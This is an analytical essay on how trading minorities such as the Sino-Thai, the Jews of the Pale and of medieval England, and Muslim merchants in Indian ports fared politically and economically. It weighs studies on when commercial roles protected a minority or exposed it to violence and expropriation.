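A group of army officers and civil servants overthrew Thailand's absolute monarchy in 1932, and officials dominated its politics for decades afterwards. Riggs (1966), in *Thailand*, called the system a "bureaucratic polity", meaning that no party, parliament or business lobby was strong enough to control the officials. Most of the leading businessmen were Chinese. Riggs called them "pariah entrepreneurs" because they could become rich but had no political standing of their own. They had to pay officials for protection.

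Chinese firms in Thailand gave generals and ministers cash, shares or board seats, and received licences and contracts in return. *The Military Regime* (Kouwsomran, 1984), which studies these ties between 1947 and 1963, attributes them to the narrow control of politics and the economy, and to the lack of formal institutions that could guarantee anyone's wealth or position. Thai rulers and Chinese businessmen both needed the ties and used them as "personal security". A general who might lose the next coup needed money for his followers. But the businessmen were probably the weaker side, because there were many of them and only a few generals worth paying.

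Chin Sophonpanich, who built up the Bangkok Bank, had the police chief Phao Siyanon as his patron. After Phao's rival Sarit Thanarat seized power in 1957, Chin moved to Hong Kong for about five years, and the bank appointed a general from the new regime as chairman. Chin's contacts abroad gave him somewhere to go, but the bank still had to find another patron.

Arrangements like these give officials a reason to keep businessmen insecure. Suppose a rice miller pays a general 15,000 baht a year to keep his licence. If the law gave every miller a secure licence, the general would lose that income. The miller has little reason to campaign for such a law, because he alone would risk offending the general, while all his competitors would share the benefit.

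In *Asian Godfathers*, Joe Studwell traces the division of labour much further back. Local rulers in Southeast Asia concentrated on keeping political power and left business to outsiders. By the nineteenth century, outsiders dominated the commercial monopolies that the Thai court granted. Studwell thinks political power outranked every other kind of power in these arrangements.

Riggs's description fitted Thailand less well as the Chinese assimilated. Their descendants took Thai names and attended Thai schools, partly by choice and partly because the government restricted Chinese schools. Mackie, in *Thailand*, prefers the term "Sino-Thai" because it emphasises that they are primarily Thai nationals. Yet he finds that nearly all their firms are still family businesses and tend to rely on networks based on kinship, clan and place of origin.

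Mass protests brought down the military government in 1973, and elections became more important over the following decades. Sino-Thai businessmen could finance parties, sit in parliament and become ministers. Kyoto Review's *Provincializing Thai Politics* describes the rise of provincial capitalists and local bosses, whose influence calls Riggs's model into question. Chuan Leekpai and Thaksin Shinawatra, both of Chinese descent, became prime minister.

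Commercial wealth did eventually lead to political power in Thailand, but the businessmen gained it as Thai citizens competing in elections, not as representatives of a Chinese minority. Assimilation and elections overlapped, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Assimilation also makes the minority's power hard to measure, because many who rose highest no longer thought of themselves as Chinese.

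### Market-dominant minorities

In *World on Fire* (2003), the legal scholar Amy Chua makes a much broader claim about "market-dominant minorities", ethnic minorities that tend to dominate the economy under market conditions. She argues that free markets make these minorities richer while elections give power to a poorer majority, and that politicians exploit the majority's resentment. The result may be a backlash against markets, an alliance between the minority and an autocrat, or violence.

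In *Vengeful majorities* (Prospect, 2003), Chua wrote that the Chinese were 1% of the population of the Philippines and controlled about 60% of the private economy, including all four airlines and nearly every bank, hotel, shopping mall and large conglomerate. She wrote that in Indonesia they were 3% of the population in 1998 and controlled roughly 70% of the private economy.

Other writers have applied the same 70% figure to different totals. Ginsburg's *Democracy, Markets and Doomsaying*, a critical review of the book, gives it as a share of all assets except land. Hoon's *Evolving Chineseness, Ethnicity and Business* (2013) quotes a "popular assertion" that the Chinese control 70% of the whole economy. BusinessWorld's *The myth of Chinese economic dominance* (1999) reports that the sociologist George Aditjondro traced the number to a 1995 study by Michael Backman. Backman estimated that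 Chinese Indonesians controlled about 73% of listed companies by market value, excluding those controlled by governments or foreigners.

These exclusions can make a big difference. Suppose an economy's businesses are worth 1,000 in total. The state owns 300, foreigners own 200, and local farmers, shopkeepers and other unlisted owners have 300. Listed local companies make up the remaining 200. A minority that controls 73% of that 200 controls 146, less than 15% of the total, unless it also owns many of the unlisted businesses.

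Aditjondro added that some of the companies were only partly Chinese. Relatives of President Suharto shared control of the Salim Group with its Chinese founder, Liem Sioe Liong. Even so, Backman counted nine of the ten largest private groups as Chinese, and Wijaya (2019) cites an estimate that Salim accounted for roughly 5% of Indonesia's GDP. Many Chinese Indonesians kept small shops, however, and the fortunes of a few tycoons are a poor guide to their position.

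The population figure is uncertain too. Databoks' *1.2% of Indonesia's population is of Chinese ethnicity* (2017) reports that the 2010 census counted 2.83 million Chinese Indonesians. Some people of Chinese descent probably reported another ethnicity after decades of pressure to assimilate.

According to Chaulia's review of Chua's book, Chua writes that the Chinese account for a third of Malaysia's population and 70% of its stock market's value. Official Malaysian figures for 1990 put the Chinese share of company capital at about 45%, but they use the face value of shares, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Owning so much of the economy did not let the Chinese write the law. From 1971 a Malay-led government used its New Economic Policy to move company ownership, university places and jobs towards Malays. Ginsburg treats Malaysia as evidence against Chua, because it kept a fairly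 open economy and held elections while ethnic violence declined.

Ginsburg also objects that her terms are too loose. Few economists would call Suharto's Indonesia a free market, and few people would call Rwanda in 1993 a democracy. Thailand combined democratic and economic reform after 1997 without a backlash against the Sino-Thai. He also doubts that immigrant traders are comparable with white farmers in Zimbabwe. He is right to doubt this, because white settlers got their land from a state they controlled, so their wealth can't show that commerce leads to political power.

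Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin (2007), in *World on Fire?*, tested Chua's prediction with data on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003. They examined whether violence rose as countries became more democratic and more open to the world economy, and whether it rose more in those with a market-dominant minority. They found no such effect worldwide, but did find one in Sub-Saharan Africa. This is a serious problem for a general version of the thesis. However, Chua says she isn't proposing a universal theory, and a worldwide average could hide an effect in a few Asian countries.

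### Patrons and political power

Chua's examples of alliances with autocrats are better evidence about political power than her ownership figures are. Ginsburg summarises her argument as being that politically weak minorities make ideal partners for an autocrat, who can offer protection in exchange for economic support. The Dutch had favoured Chinese revenue farmers in Java for much the same reason.

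After independence in 1961, Sierra Leone's government denied citizenship to people of "European or Asiatic origin", including the Lebanese. In the 1970s, President Siaka Stevens formed an alliance with five Lebanese diamond dealers, in which he protected the Lebanese and the dealers gave him and other officials a share of their profits. The dealers had real influence over the president, but people without citizenship could not vote for a successor who would honour the deal.

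Suharto's government in Indonesia went further. From 1966, according to Wijaya, it took on a small group of Chinese capitalists as clients, at the expense of their political rights and cultural freedom. Its members got cheap access to the forests and virtual immunity from forestry regulations for decades. One of them, Prajogo Pangestu, controlled 5.5 million hectares of forest and borrowed more than $1 billion from the state.

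Being able to ignore a law for decades is much like being able to change it, and a borrower who owes the state $1 billion has some power over it. But Prajogo could not take a forest abroad, so the exit argument cannot explain his privileges, which depended on Suharto's favour. When Suharto fell in 1998, tens of billions of dollars belonging to his Chinese associates left the country, by Chua's account, and rioters attacked Chinese shopkeepers who had never shared in the privileges.

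Businessmen who could vote and hold office had an alternative to relying on a patron. When one Thai party lost power, a Sino-Thai businessman could support another or stand for parliament himself. Voters kept re-electing Rothschild while Parliament kept him out, though he also needed a majority of its members to change the rules.

Wealth may help a minority win these rights, but having many members can be more effective. Catholics won the right to sit in the British Parliament in 1829, while Rothschild did not take his seat until 1858. Most of them were poor Irish tenants and labourers, and the government gave way largely because it feared an uprising in Ireland, where Catholics were the majority.

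## Does the commercial role protect a minority or expose it to violence?

A minority without votes or office depends partly on its neighbours wanting it to stay. Montesquieu thought trade gave them a reason to want this, and wrote in 1748 that commerce cures destructive prejudices. If villagers sell grain to a minority and buy salt from it, they lose a buyer and a supplier when they drive it out. Violence should therefore be rarer where two groups complement each other economically than where they compete. Robert Bates and Donald Horowitz developed this argument in the 1970s and 1980s, and many economists still accept it.

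In *Is Anti-Semitism Generic?* (2005), the economist Thomas Sowell argues that working as middlemen exposed Jews, overseas Chinese, Armenians, Lebanese and others to similar hostility. Customers don't see middlemen produce anything. A shopkeeper who buys a sack of rice and sells it for more seems to have done nothing but raise the price, so people call him a parasite. Bonacich traced the hostility to real conflicts of interest, whereas Sowell thinks much of it comes from misunderstanding what middlemen do.

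Evidence from a prison camp partly supports Sowell. In 1945 the economist R. A. Radford, who had been a prisoner of war, described how inmates traded the contents of their Red Cross parcels. Some made a profit by carrying goods between parts of the camp where prices differed. In one story, a priest set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a whole extra parcel. Radford found that opinion was hostile to these middlemen, although they had started with the same rations as everyone else. People can evidently resent the role without any ethnic difference, but Radford describes grumbling and attempts to fix prices, not riots.

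Sowell's argument also doesn't explain when violence breaks out. People in a town may leave its Chinese shopkeepers alone for forty years and then attack them, although the shopkeepers do the same work throughout. To explain the attack, we need to know what else changed that year and why some other towns had no violence.

### Pogroms in the Pale of Settlement

The most detailed evidence on both questions comes from the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire to which the state confined most of its Jews. They had the legal status of merchants, and in most of the Pale they could not farm or own arable land until 1917. According to the 1897 census, Jews made up 11.3% of the Pale's population, 92% of its grain traders, 37% of its moneylenders and 0.6% of its agricultural workers.

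For *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya collected the dates and places of 638 pogroms (mob attacks on Jews as a group) that took place between 1800 and 1927. Most came in three waves, in 1881–1882, 1903–1906 and 1917–1921. Their severity varied greatly. A mob in Balta killed two people and pillaged about 1,200 houses and shops in 1882, while as many as 1,700 people died in Proskurov in 1919.

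They divided the Pale into 576 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and recorded whether each cell had a pogrom in each year, which produced 73,728 observations. The average chance of a pogrom in a cell was 0.52% a year, or about one year in 190.

#### Measuring bad harvests and political turmoil

Harvest records from the period are patchy, so Grosfeld and colleagues identified local crop failures using temperatures that climatologists had reconstructed from sources such as tree rings and lake sediments. They counted a spring as a crop failure if it was among the hottest 5% for that grid cell, having found that such springs cut a province's grain yield by about 20%. The reconstructed temperatures were not unusual in 1880–1882, although historians agree that harvests were terrible just before the first wave of pogroms. For those years, Grosfeld and colleagues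 also counted a crop failure in any province that received emergency grain from the government.

A second measure tracks high grain prices. The Pale was a single grain market, so a crop failure in the main producing areas raised prices everywhere for about two years. Bread could therefore be expensive in a town even after a good local harvest.

To measure political turmoil, they listed every violent succession, defeat in war, invasion, general political strike and revolution, and also counted the year after each as a year of turmoil. As a check, they compared the list with the extra interest that investors demanded on Russian government bonds over British ones. This extra interest rose sharply in every episode.

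The main equation, with the less important terms left out, is:

chance of a pogrom = β × *E* × *P* × *M* + cell effect + year effect

*E* is 1 in a year of crop failure or high prices and 0 otherwise, *P* is 1 during turmoil, and *M* is the share of Jews among local moneylenders or grain traders. The cell effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole Pale at once. β then measures the extra danger in places with more Jewish middlemen when both crises coincided.

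#### The estimates

During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the yearly chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and high grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. In calm years, neither made pogroms more likely, and even the famine of 1891, the empire's largest, did not set off a wave of violence. Crop failures during turmoil were no more severe than those in calm years.

The danger also depended on what share of local moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish. When turmoil, a local crop failure and high prices coincided, the predicted chance of a pogrom was 12.5% where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. It was zero where there were no Jewish moneylenders and Jews made up 17.6% of grain traders, the lowest share in the Pale.

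A larger Jewish share of moneylenders increased the danger of violence where the local harvest had failed, and a larger Jewish share of grain traders increased it when prices were high across the Pale. Grosfeld and colleagues found no consistent increase where Jews dominated crafts, transport or trade in other goods. This counts against Sowell's general version of the argument, because cloth merchants, for example, were middlemen too.

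### How debt can turn into violence

Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern by what happens when a borrower cannot repay a loan. Moneylenders in the Pale lent to the same peasants year after year. After a bad harvest, they commonly postponed or forgave the debt, in effect insuring the peasants against crop failure, because a peasant who kept his farm would borrow and repay again.

Suppose a peasant owes 10 roubles and his crop fails. The lender could force him to sell his cow now and recover 6 roubles, or wait for the next harvest. If there is a 95% chance that the peasant will still be farming and able to pay, waiting is worth 9.5 roubles on average, plus the profit on future loans, so the lender waits.

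Suppose a lender can demand 6 roubles from a peasant now or wait for 10 next year. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of repayment is above 60%. An assassination or a war can lower that chance. When Alexander II was assassinated in 1881, many former serfs feared that his successor would bring back serfdom, which Alexander had abolished twenty years earlier. In wartime, the army might conscript the borrower. If the chance of repayment falls to 50%, waiting is worth only 5 roubles, and the lender does better by demanding the 6 now. Although the peasant is as honest as before, he can no longer make a believable promise about next year.

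A borrower whose crop had failed might be unable to pay for another year. Before 1917, Russian courts enforced debts fairly well, so he could expect to lose his cow. An attack might drive the lender away or destroy his records. Borrowers might even attack before the lender demanded payment, since they could guess that he was about to.

Grain traders were in a similar position. They sold seed to peasants and grain to townspeople on credit, and buyers were least able to pay when prices were high. A trader who doubted he would be repaid had to ask for cash from people who had none.

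This account explains why both crises were necessary. Borrowers could repay after a good harvest even during a revolution, and lenders could wait out a famine if politics were stable. A similar breakdown led to the Deccan riots of 1875 in western India, when peasants attacked moneylenders and burned debt bonds. Colonial legal reforms, rather than political turmoil, had undermined the long-term relationship between lender and borrower there.

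The study's panel records harvests, occupations and pogroms but not loans, so the refusal to postpone debts is an inference from where and when the violence occurred. It is a persuasive explanation for violence by peasants who owed money, but it explains less about why people without debts rioted, or why mobs murdered and raped people who had never lent money.

#### Were Jews scapegoats?

VoxEU's *Political and economic drivers of pogroms*, a summary of the research by the same economists, rejects the common explanation that the majority blamed Jews for whatever went wrong. If people had been looking for a scapegoat, they would have attacked Jews whatever their occupation, and in any disaster, including the famine of 1891.

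A lower risk of punishment does not seem to explain the link between turmoil and violence. The state could still punish rioters during the first two waves, and often did. Law enforcement collapsed only in the third, and the results hold both before and after 1917. If the police had simply lost control, theft, murder and arson should have shown the same pattern before 1917, but they did not.

Looting does not fully explain the violence either. Grosfeld and colleagues found no evidence that Jewish moneylenders and grain traders were richer than Jews who traded in other goods. Most Jews in the Pale were poor.

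These arguments are convincing against simple scapegoating, but more specific blame could produce much the same pattern. People may blame grain sellers when bread is expensive and their creditors when the harvest fails. Historians have found both complaints. In that case, turmoil could matter because of the stories that came with it. In 1881 antisemitic groups spread a rumour that Jews had killed the tsar, and in 1905 radical monarchists blamed Jews for the revolution.

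The study's results suggest that prejudice may also have contributed. During turmoil, pogroms were more likely in places where mobs had attacked Jews before 1800, and where more antisemitic books had circulated among people able to read them. Debt probably acted together with this hostility. A peasant who already believed that Jews cheated him was more likely to treat an unpaid debt as a reason to attack the whole community.

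#### Do the estimates show a cause?

The occupational figures come from 1897, after the first wave of pogroms. If lenders had fled the places that mobs attacked in 1881, the figures would undercount the Jewish lenders who lived there before the attacks, and the study would understate the danger of lending. Later censuses suggest that this happened, since Jewish middlemen outside Kiev were more likely than other Jews to leave areas with pogroms.

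The bias could also go the other way if hostile neighbours had pushed Jews into lending and grain trading. No natural experiment assigned these jobs at random, so Grosfeld and colleagues tested this indirectly. Jews made up a larger share of grain traders in places with a history of antisemitism, but this link disappeared once they allowed for how separate Jewish and Christian occupations were in general. When they compared neighbouring cells with similar levels of urbanisation, those with an above-average share of Jewish lenders or grain traders still had a 2.4 to 3.5 percentage point higher chance of a pogrom during a double crisis. Unmeasured factors would need to be about twice as important as the measured ones to account for the results.

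The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on place, because the thousands of observations cover only three waves, each with its own political circumstances. The second wave also fits imperfectly, since many pogroms took place in 1905, between two periods of high grain prices. Grosfeld and colleagues can account for that year by assuming that the earlier price shock lasted longer. VoxEU's claim that waves occurred "when and only when" the two crises coincided is a little too strong.

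Because records of deaths are unreliable, the study also counts a pogrom that killed two people the same as one that killed 1,700. Its results can therefore show what made an outbreak more likely, but very little about what made one deadly.

### Muslim traders in India's medieval ports

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) describes a trading minority that had much better relations with its neighbours. Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. Jha argues that Hindus in the ports had little to gain by attacking them, and that the resulting habits of cooperation outlasted the trade by centuries.

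In his model, outsiders can move elsewhere more easily than locals can. If both groups make the same goods, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes his property and may also frighten away a competitor. If the outsider supplies something that locals cannot make, driving him away raises its price. Peace also requires that locals cannot copy the service or seize whatever makes it possible, and that they get a share of the profits. Otherwise a small group of rich traders becomes a tempting target, especially in a crisis, when people care less about next year's trade.

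Muslim shipping met these conditions unusually well. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported an enormous textile market that non-Muslims could not enter. A Hindu mob could steal a Muslim merchant's cloth but not his access to Mecca. Overland trade was easier to copy because merchants could divide a long route into short stages and pass goods from one to the next, which was impossible on an ocean crossing.

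The profits also spread more widely than in most trading minorities. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could follow the pilgrimage routes without belonging to a particular family or clan. When prices rose, more Muslims entered the trade and competition brought prices down. The closed networks of the Maghribi traders and the Hokkien rubber dealers, by contrast, made their members money partly by keeping others out.

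In 1528 the Muslim cleric Zayn al-Din al-Malibari wrote that it was remarkable how well the Hindu rulers of the Malabar coast treated Muslims, given that Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population. He attributed the growth of the ports to Muslim trade. Further north, the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple town of Somnath in 1026 and killed an unknown number of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the port next door.

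#### Counting riots

Jha identified 59 towns that had been overseas trading ports before Europeans took over the trade, and compared them with other towns in colonial India. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the former ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, compared with 42% of the other towns. After allowing for geography and other differences, he found that the ports had about a fifth as many riots. They were poorer and more religiously mixed than similar towns, which should have made violence more likely. From 1950 to 1995 they had roughly half as many riots as similar towns.

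Something else about the coast might explain this, so Jha made more comparisons. Ports that were active in 1907 had no fewer riots than other towns, which suggests that modern sea trade was not responsible. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up too much for ocean-going ships by 1901, but in most comparisons they were still 20 to 27 percentage points less likely to have had a riot. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, seemed to have more riots than average, although that difference shrank when he compared towns within the same province.

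Muslim traders might also have chosen ports whose people were already peaceful. To test this, Jha used natural harbours on the medieval coastline, which determined where ships could shelter but should not have affected how tolerant people were. The estimates were similar in size but very imprecise. Across the 248 towns in his main sample, the chance of any riot was 25 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 54 points, so this test alone cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. Local officials may also have failed to report riots in small towns, but the difference was greatest in larger and more mixed ports, where a riot would have been hard to overlook.

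The riot figures are also only indirect evidence that complementarity kept the peace while it lasted, because they begin in 1850, more than a century after Muslims had lost control of the ocean trade. For the earlier period, Jha relies on travellers' accounts and inscriptions, which may describe busy ports more favourably than the full record would.

#### Surat and Ahmadabad

Surat and Ahmadabad are less than 140 miles apart and have similar shares of Muslims. In 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting that killed more than 324 people, while Surat had much less violence. Surat was the main port for pilgrims to Mecca under the Mughal emperors. Ahmadabad was a capital founded by Muslim rulers, where Hindu and Muslim weavers competed to sell to the court. Its communities lived in 356 walled enclosures whose gates they barred at night.

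Jha attributes part of the difference to how the Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in Surat, are organised. Their religious leader can influence which trades members enter, and many sell goods such as hardware and leather that caste Hindus traditionally avoided. When a Bohra family in Mombasa asked to switch from hardware to foodstuffs, the leader refused. The community also pays for clinics that serve non-Bohras and helps its neighbours after disasters. In this way it keeps its trades complementary to its neighbours' and shares some of the gains, as the model requires.

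Surat had serious riots in December 1992, but the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney found that most of the killing took place in new industrial shantytowns rather than the old city. This fits Jha's argument fairly well, because recent migrants in the shantytowns had no part in the older arrangements.

In a 2005 survey, Muslims made up about 18% of urban residents but nearly 40% of small traders in districts whose main town was a medieval port. They were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours, and were seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to report a lot of conflict nearby. If commerce by itself provoked violence, these districts should have been among the most violent.

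### When the majority learns to lend

A minority that is the only provider of a service may become replaceable later. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) studies this in Germany, where the Catholic ban on lending at interest had given Jewish moneylenders an advantage. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants relaxed the ban and entered the business, while Catholic regions kept the ban.

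Becker and Pascali compared the persecution of Jews in German cities before and after the Reformation. Persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as lenders. In those cities, Protestant lenders had the most to gain from getting rid of them.

Religion is the obvious rival explanation. In 1543 Martin Luther published a treatise urging rulers to burn synagogues, which his followers had good reason to read. Preaching alone does not easily explain why the change was greater in lending cities, but Luther also attacked Jews for usury. His message might have appealed most to people who owed money to Jewish lenders, even without competition from Protestant lenders. The study therefore supports the competition argument but does not completely separate the effect of competition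 from that of Luther's ideas.

*Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) compares towns with Jewish communities during the Black Death of 1347–1352, when rumours spread that Jews were poisoning wells. It uses records of persecutions and estimates of how many people died in each town. Persecution was less likely where Jews played an important part in lending or trade. It was also less likely where more people died, perhaps because the survivors needed the useful residents who remained.

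Medieval death rates are rough estimates, and plague deaths in Strasbourg cannot have influenced the decision to kill Jews there, because the citizens burned hundreds of them in February 1349, before the plague reached the city. Strasbourg also suggests that providing credit did not reliably protect Jews. The city cancelled debts to Jews after the massacre, and a local chronicler later wrote that they would have escaped burning if they had been poor and the lords had owed them nothing. Lending may have protected Jewish lenders in the average town while giving powerful debtors in a particular town a motive to kill them.

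### When complementarity protects

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears when we compare their circumstances. The table leaves out many local differences, and its entries on the future are judgements.

| Case | Could the majority replace the service? | Main relation | Did the future look secure? | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean ports | Not easily | Trade | For long periods | Low by most accounts; fewer riots later |
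| The Pale in calm years | Not quickly | Debt and grain sold on credit | Yes | No increase after bad harvests |
| The Pale in turmoil | Not quickly | Debt and grain sold on credit | No | A sharp increase after bad harvests |
| Protestant Germany after 1517 | Yes | Debt | Less and less for Jewish lenders | More than in Catholic areas |
| Towns with Jewish lenders in the Black Death | Not easily | Debt and trade | No | Less likely than in other towns with Jews |

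The best-supported explanation is that a minority loses protection when the majority can do its work. When Protestants could lend money themselves, Jewish lenders became their competitors. But being hard to replace was not enough to protect Jews in the Pale of Settlement, where they handled nearly all the grain trade and mobs still attacked them.

Debt makes a relationship more fragile than ordinary trade does. A customer who cannot afford cloth this year can go without, but a borrower who cannot repay still owes the money and may gain if the lender dies or flees. The cloth customer would gain from attacking the merchant only by looting. Nobody has tested this difference directly. The best evidence is that trade in other goods did not predict pogroms in the Pale, and that Muslims in India's ports mainly supplied shipping, while Hindu and Jain bankers did much of the lending in western India.

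Security matters because the benefits of attacking a minority are immediate, while the benefits of keeping it come later. Suppose 30 of a village's 200 households each owe the only lender 10 roubles, and without him every household would pay 3 roubles a year more for credit and grain. If the debtors drive him out, each is 7 roubles better off after one year but 2 roubles worse off after four. A debtor therefore has a reason to leave the lender alone if he expects to be farming there in four years, but not if he expects the army to take him next spring.

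The other 170 households lose from the start, but to avoid the loss they would have to stop the attack, and each may prefer to stay indoors. Complementarity therefore protects a minority only if the people who would lose from the violence can restrain those who would gain. In Gujarat and Malabar, guilds and inter-religious organisations arranged boycotts and petitions when someone threatened a member of either community.

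A strong government can restrain the violence instead. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), cited by Grosfeld and colleagues, found that cold growing seasons led to more persecution of Jews in European cities between 1100 and 1600, but not afterwards. The effect was weaker in places with a longer history of organised states. They argue that rulers who needed Jewish credit became better able to protect the lenders. Jews in the Pale had no comparable value to the tsar.

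*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a Rocking Our Priors podcast page about Jha's work, adds that being able to leave, which can win a minority better terms from rulers, also helps keep the peace with its neighbours. A Muslim shipowner could take his trade to another port, but most Jews could not legally move from the Pale to the rest of Russia. However, a creditor's threat to leave would not have deterred a peasant who wanted to be rid of him.

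The Black Death fits these conditions least well. The future looked very insecure and many Jews were lenders, but their economic role seems to have made persecution less likely. This may be because plague killed people but left their fields and money behind, so survivors could often repay their debts, whereas a failed harvest leaves debtors alive but less able to repay. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that debtors' ability to pay matters as much as confidence in the future.

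### Would access to land have made Jews safer?

The Pale also offers a little evidence on whether the restrictions themselves increased the danger. In Novorossiya, in the south, an 1804 law allowed Jews to buy and rent land, and some founded agricultural colonies. During political turmoil, pogroms were less likely where Jews made up a larger share of the agricultural workforce. Each additional percentage point was associated with a yearly chance of a pogrom about 0.8 percentage points lower, or 0.4 points lower after controlling for other Jewish occupations.

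Grosfeld and colleagues warn that this does not prove farming protected Jews. Places with a history of anti-Jewish violence had fewer Jewish farmers, probably in part because hostile neighbours and officials had kept them off the land. Where Jews could farm, the tolerance that let them do so may also have prevented pogroms. Jews also never made up more than about 4% of the agricultural workforce in any cell, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had farmed in large numbers. They might have met a different kind of hostility as competitors for land.

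The ban also did not turn most Jews into lenders. Only about 0.1% of Jews in the Pale were moneylenders and 5% were grain traders, while a quarter worked in crafts. An average cell had 7,645 Jewish residents, including 15 moneylenders and 323 grain traders. By a very imprecise estimate, one more Jewish moneylender and one more Jewish grain trader together raised the danger during a double crisis as much as 670 more Jewish residents. The victims of large pogroms included people of all ages and many occupations, so a tailor who had never lent money could lose his home because of debts owed to someone else.

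## Is commercial wealth harder to seize than land?

Commercial wealth ought to be harder to seize than land, because a merchant can bury coins or keep a balance with a partner in another port. Nobody can hide or move a field, and a new owner can harvest it the next summer. Rioters can still carry off a shopkeeper's goods, though, and a government can use its courts, tax offices and border guards to take wealth that no mob could reach.

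Henry III had forbidden Jews to leave England, and in 1254 officials refused permission to Elias of London, a leader of the English Jews. He later escaped with some of his wealth in the form of bonds, the written records of what borrowers owed him. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) reports that the king prosecuted him for having "thievishly carried off Our proper chattels". But the borrowers were in England, and an exile would have had great trouble making them pay.

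A ruler who cannot find or carry off a merchant's wealth can still take much of its value. He can cancel the debts people owe the merchant, tax him at a special rate, withdraw his licence to trade, or charge him for leaving the country.

### Cancelled debts in medieval England

Loans are normally hard for officials to see, but the English Crown changed that. By 1200 Christian financiers had largely stopped lending against bonds, and a Jewish community of perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people had taken over almost all of this business. In March 1190 a mob led by indebted landowners massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of their debts. Richard I's government responded in 1194 by banning unrecorded Jewish loans. Each major town kept copies of the bonds in a locked chest, and two Christians and two Jews held the keys. A royal department, the Exchequer of the Jewry, ran the system.

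The registry protected Jewish lenders. Rioters found it harder to wipe out a debt, and royal officers could seize a defaulter's land and goods, a service Christian lenders did not have. The Crown also capped interest at twopence per pound a week, about 43% a year. It limited how many Jewish lenders could settle in a town, which reduced competition and preserved profits that the Crown could tax.

But the king could also use the registry to see exactly what the lenders owned. In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time and allowed several years for payment. In 1241 he ordered a census of all Jews over 12, had the chests sealed and sent clerks to list every bond. He then demanded £13,333. Aaron of York's share was £3,591, enough to pay a farm labourer for more than 200,000 days at the wages of 1300. Before the community had finished paying, Henry demanded another £40,000.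 Historians disagree about how much of such sums the Crown collected, but Koyama follows recent estimates that it collected most of what it demanded in the 1240s.

Jewish lenders could raise the cash to pay a tax only by calling in loans early or selling bonds at a deep discount, often to royal courtiers. Suppose a knight owes £100 and has pledged a manor worth £150. His lender would normally let him pay late, but now sells the bond to a courtier for £50. The courtier demands the £100 at once and takes the manor when the knight cannot pay. A Christian borrower could therefore lose his land because of a tax on Jewish lenders, and many small landowners blamed the whole system.

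Cancelling a debt was even simpler than taxing it. In 1244 Henry pardoned £110 that the nobleman Simon de Montfort owed to David of Oxford. Twenty years later, de Montfort led a rebellion against the king, and his followers destroyed the chests that held the loan records. Between October 1264 and June 1265 de Montfort pardoned 60 men the debts they owed to Jews, which won him supporters at no cost to himself. A government that confiscates a field has to find someone to farm it, but it can cancel a debt just by ceasing to enforce it, because the borrower already has the money.

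### The bargain of 1290

By the 1270s Jewish lenders could no longer pay large taxes, and parliament had repeatedly asked the king to stop their moneylending. Edward I banned it in 1275 and received a tax on wool exports in return. Some Jews went on lending. In 1289 Edward came back from Gascony owing £110,000 to the Riccardi, a firm of Italian bankers. The next year he expelled the Jews, and parliament granted him a tax worth £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received.

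Koyama argues that Edward expelled the Jews in return for the tax. Edward had a reputation for breaking promises, and in 1285 he had openly considered making Jewish lending legal again. He could not easily revive the business once the lenders had gone, so expelling them made his promise to end it believable. This account explains what Edward did with the seized property better than simple robbery does. He gave most of the houses to his supporters, and he never collected most of the money owed on the bonds, which were worth about £20,000. The exiles could take their movable possessions but lost their buildings and the money people owed them.

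No details of the negotiations survive, so the bargain is an inference from its timing and from parliament's earlier demands. Koyama also argues that religious hatred cannot explain why the Crown had forbidden Jews to leave. But those bans date from the 1240s and 1250s, when Henry was still taxing the lenders heavily, so they are weak evidence of what his son wanted in 1290. In *Banishing Usury*, Dorin (2015) finds that from the mid-thirteenth century rulers across western Europe also expelled foreign Christians who lent at interest, mostly Italians, and that from 1274 the Church commanded them to do so. Hostility to usury probably mattered more in England than Koyama allows. Dorin's evidence also suggests that foreign lenders were vulnerable whatever their religion.

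### Turkey's wealth tax of 1942

Turkey's government taxed wealth without the kind of detailed records that the English Crown used to tax its lenders. In November 1942, with about a million men mobilised and prices rising fast, it announced a one-time tax on wealth. The law did not mention religion, but officials drew up separate lists for Muslims and non-Muslims. *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey* (Ağır and Artunç, 2017) relies partly on the memoir of Faik Ökte, who ran Istanbul's finance department at the time. By his account, a rich Muslim merchant owed an eighth of his estimated income for the previous year, while a non-Muslim owed half.

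Officials knew very little about anyone's income. They questioned banks, other merchants and committees of Muslim politicians and tradesmen, and often guessed. Hiding income therefore did not protect a merchant, because officials could assign him any figure they chose and he could not challenge it in court. Taxpayers filed 24,316 petitions, but reductions came to only about 4% of the 465 million lira assessed, and most of these reductions corrected factual errors or duplicate bills.

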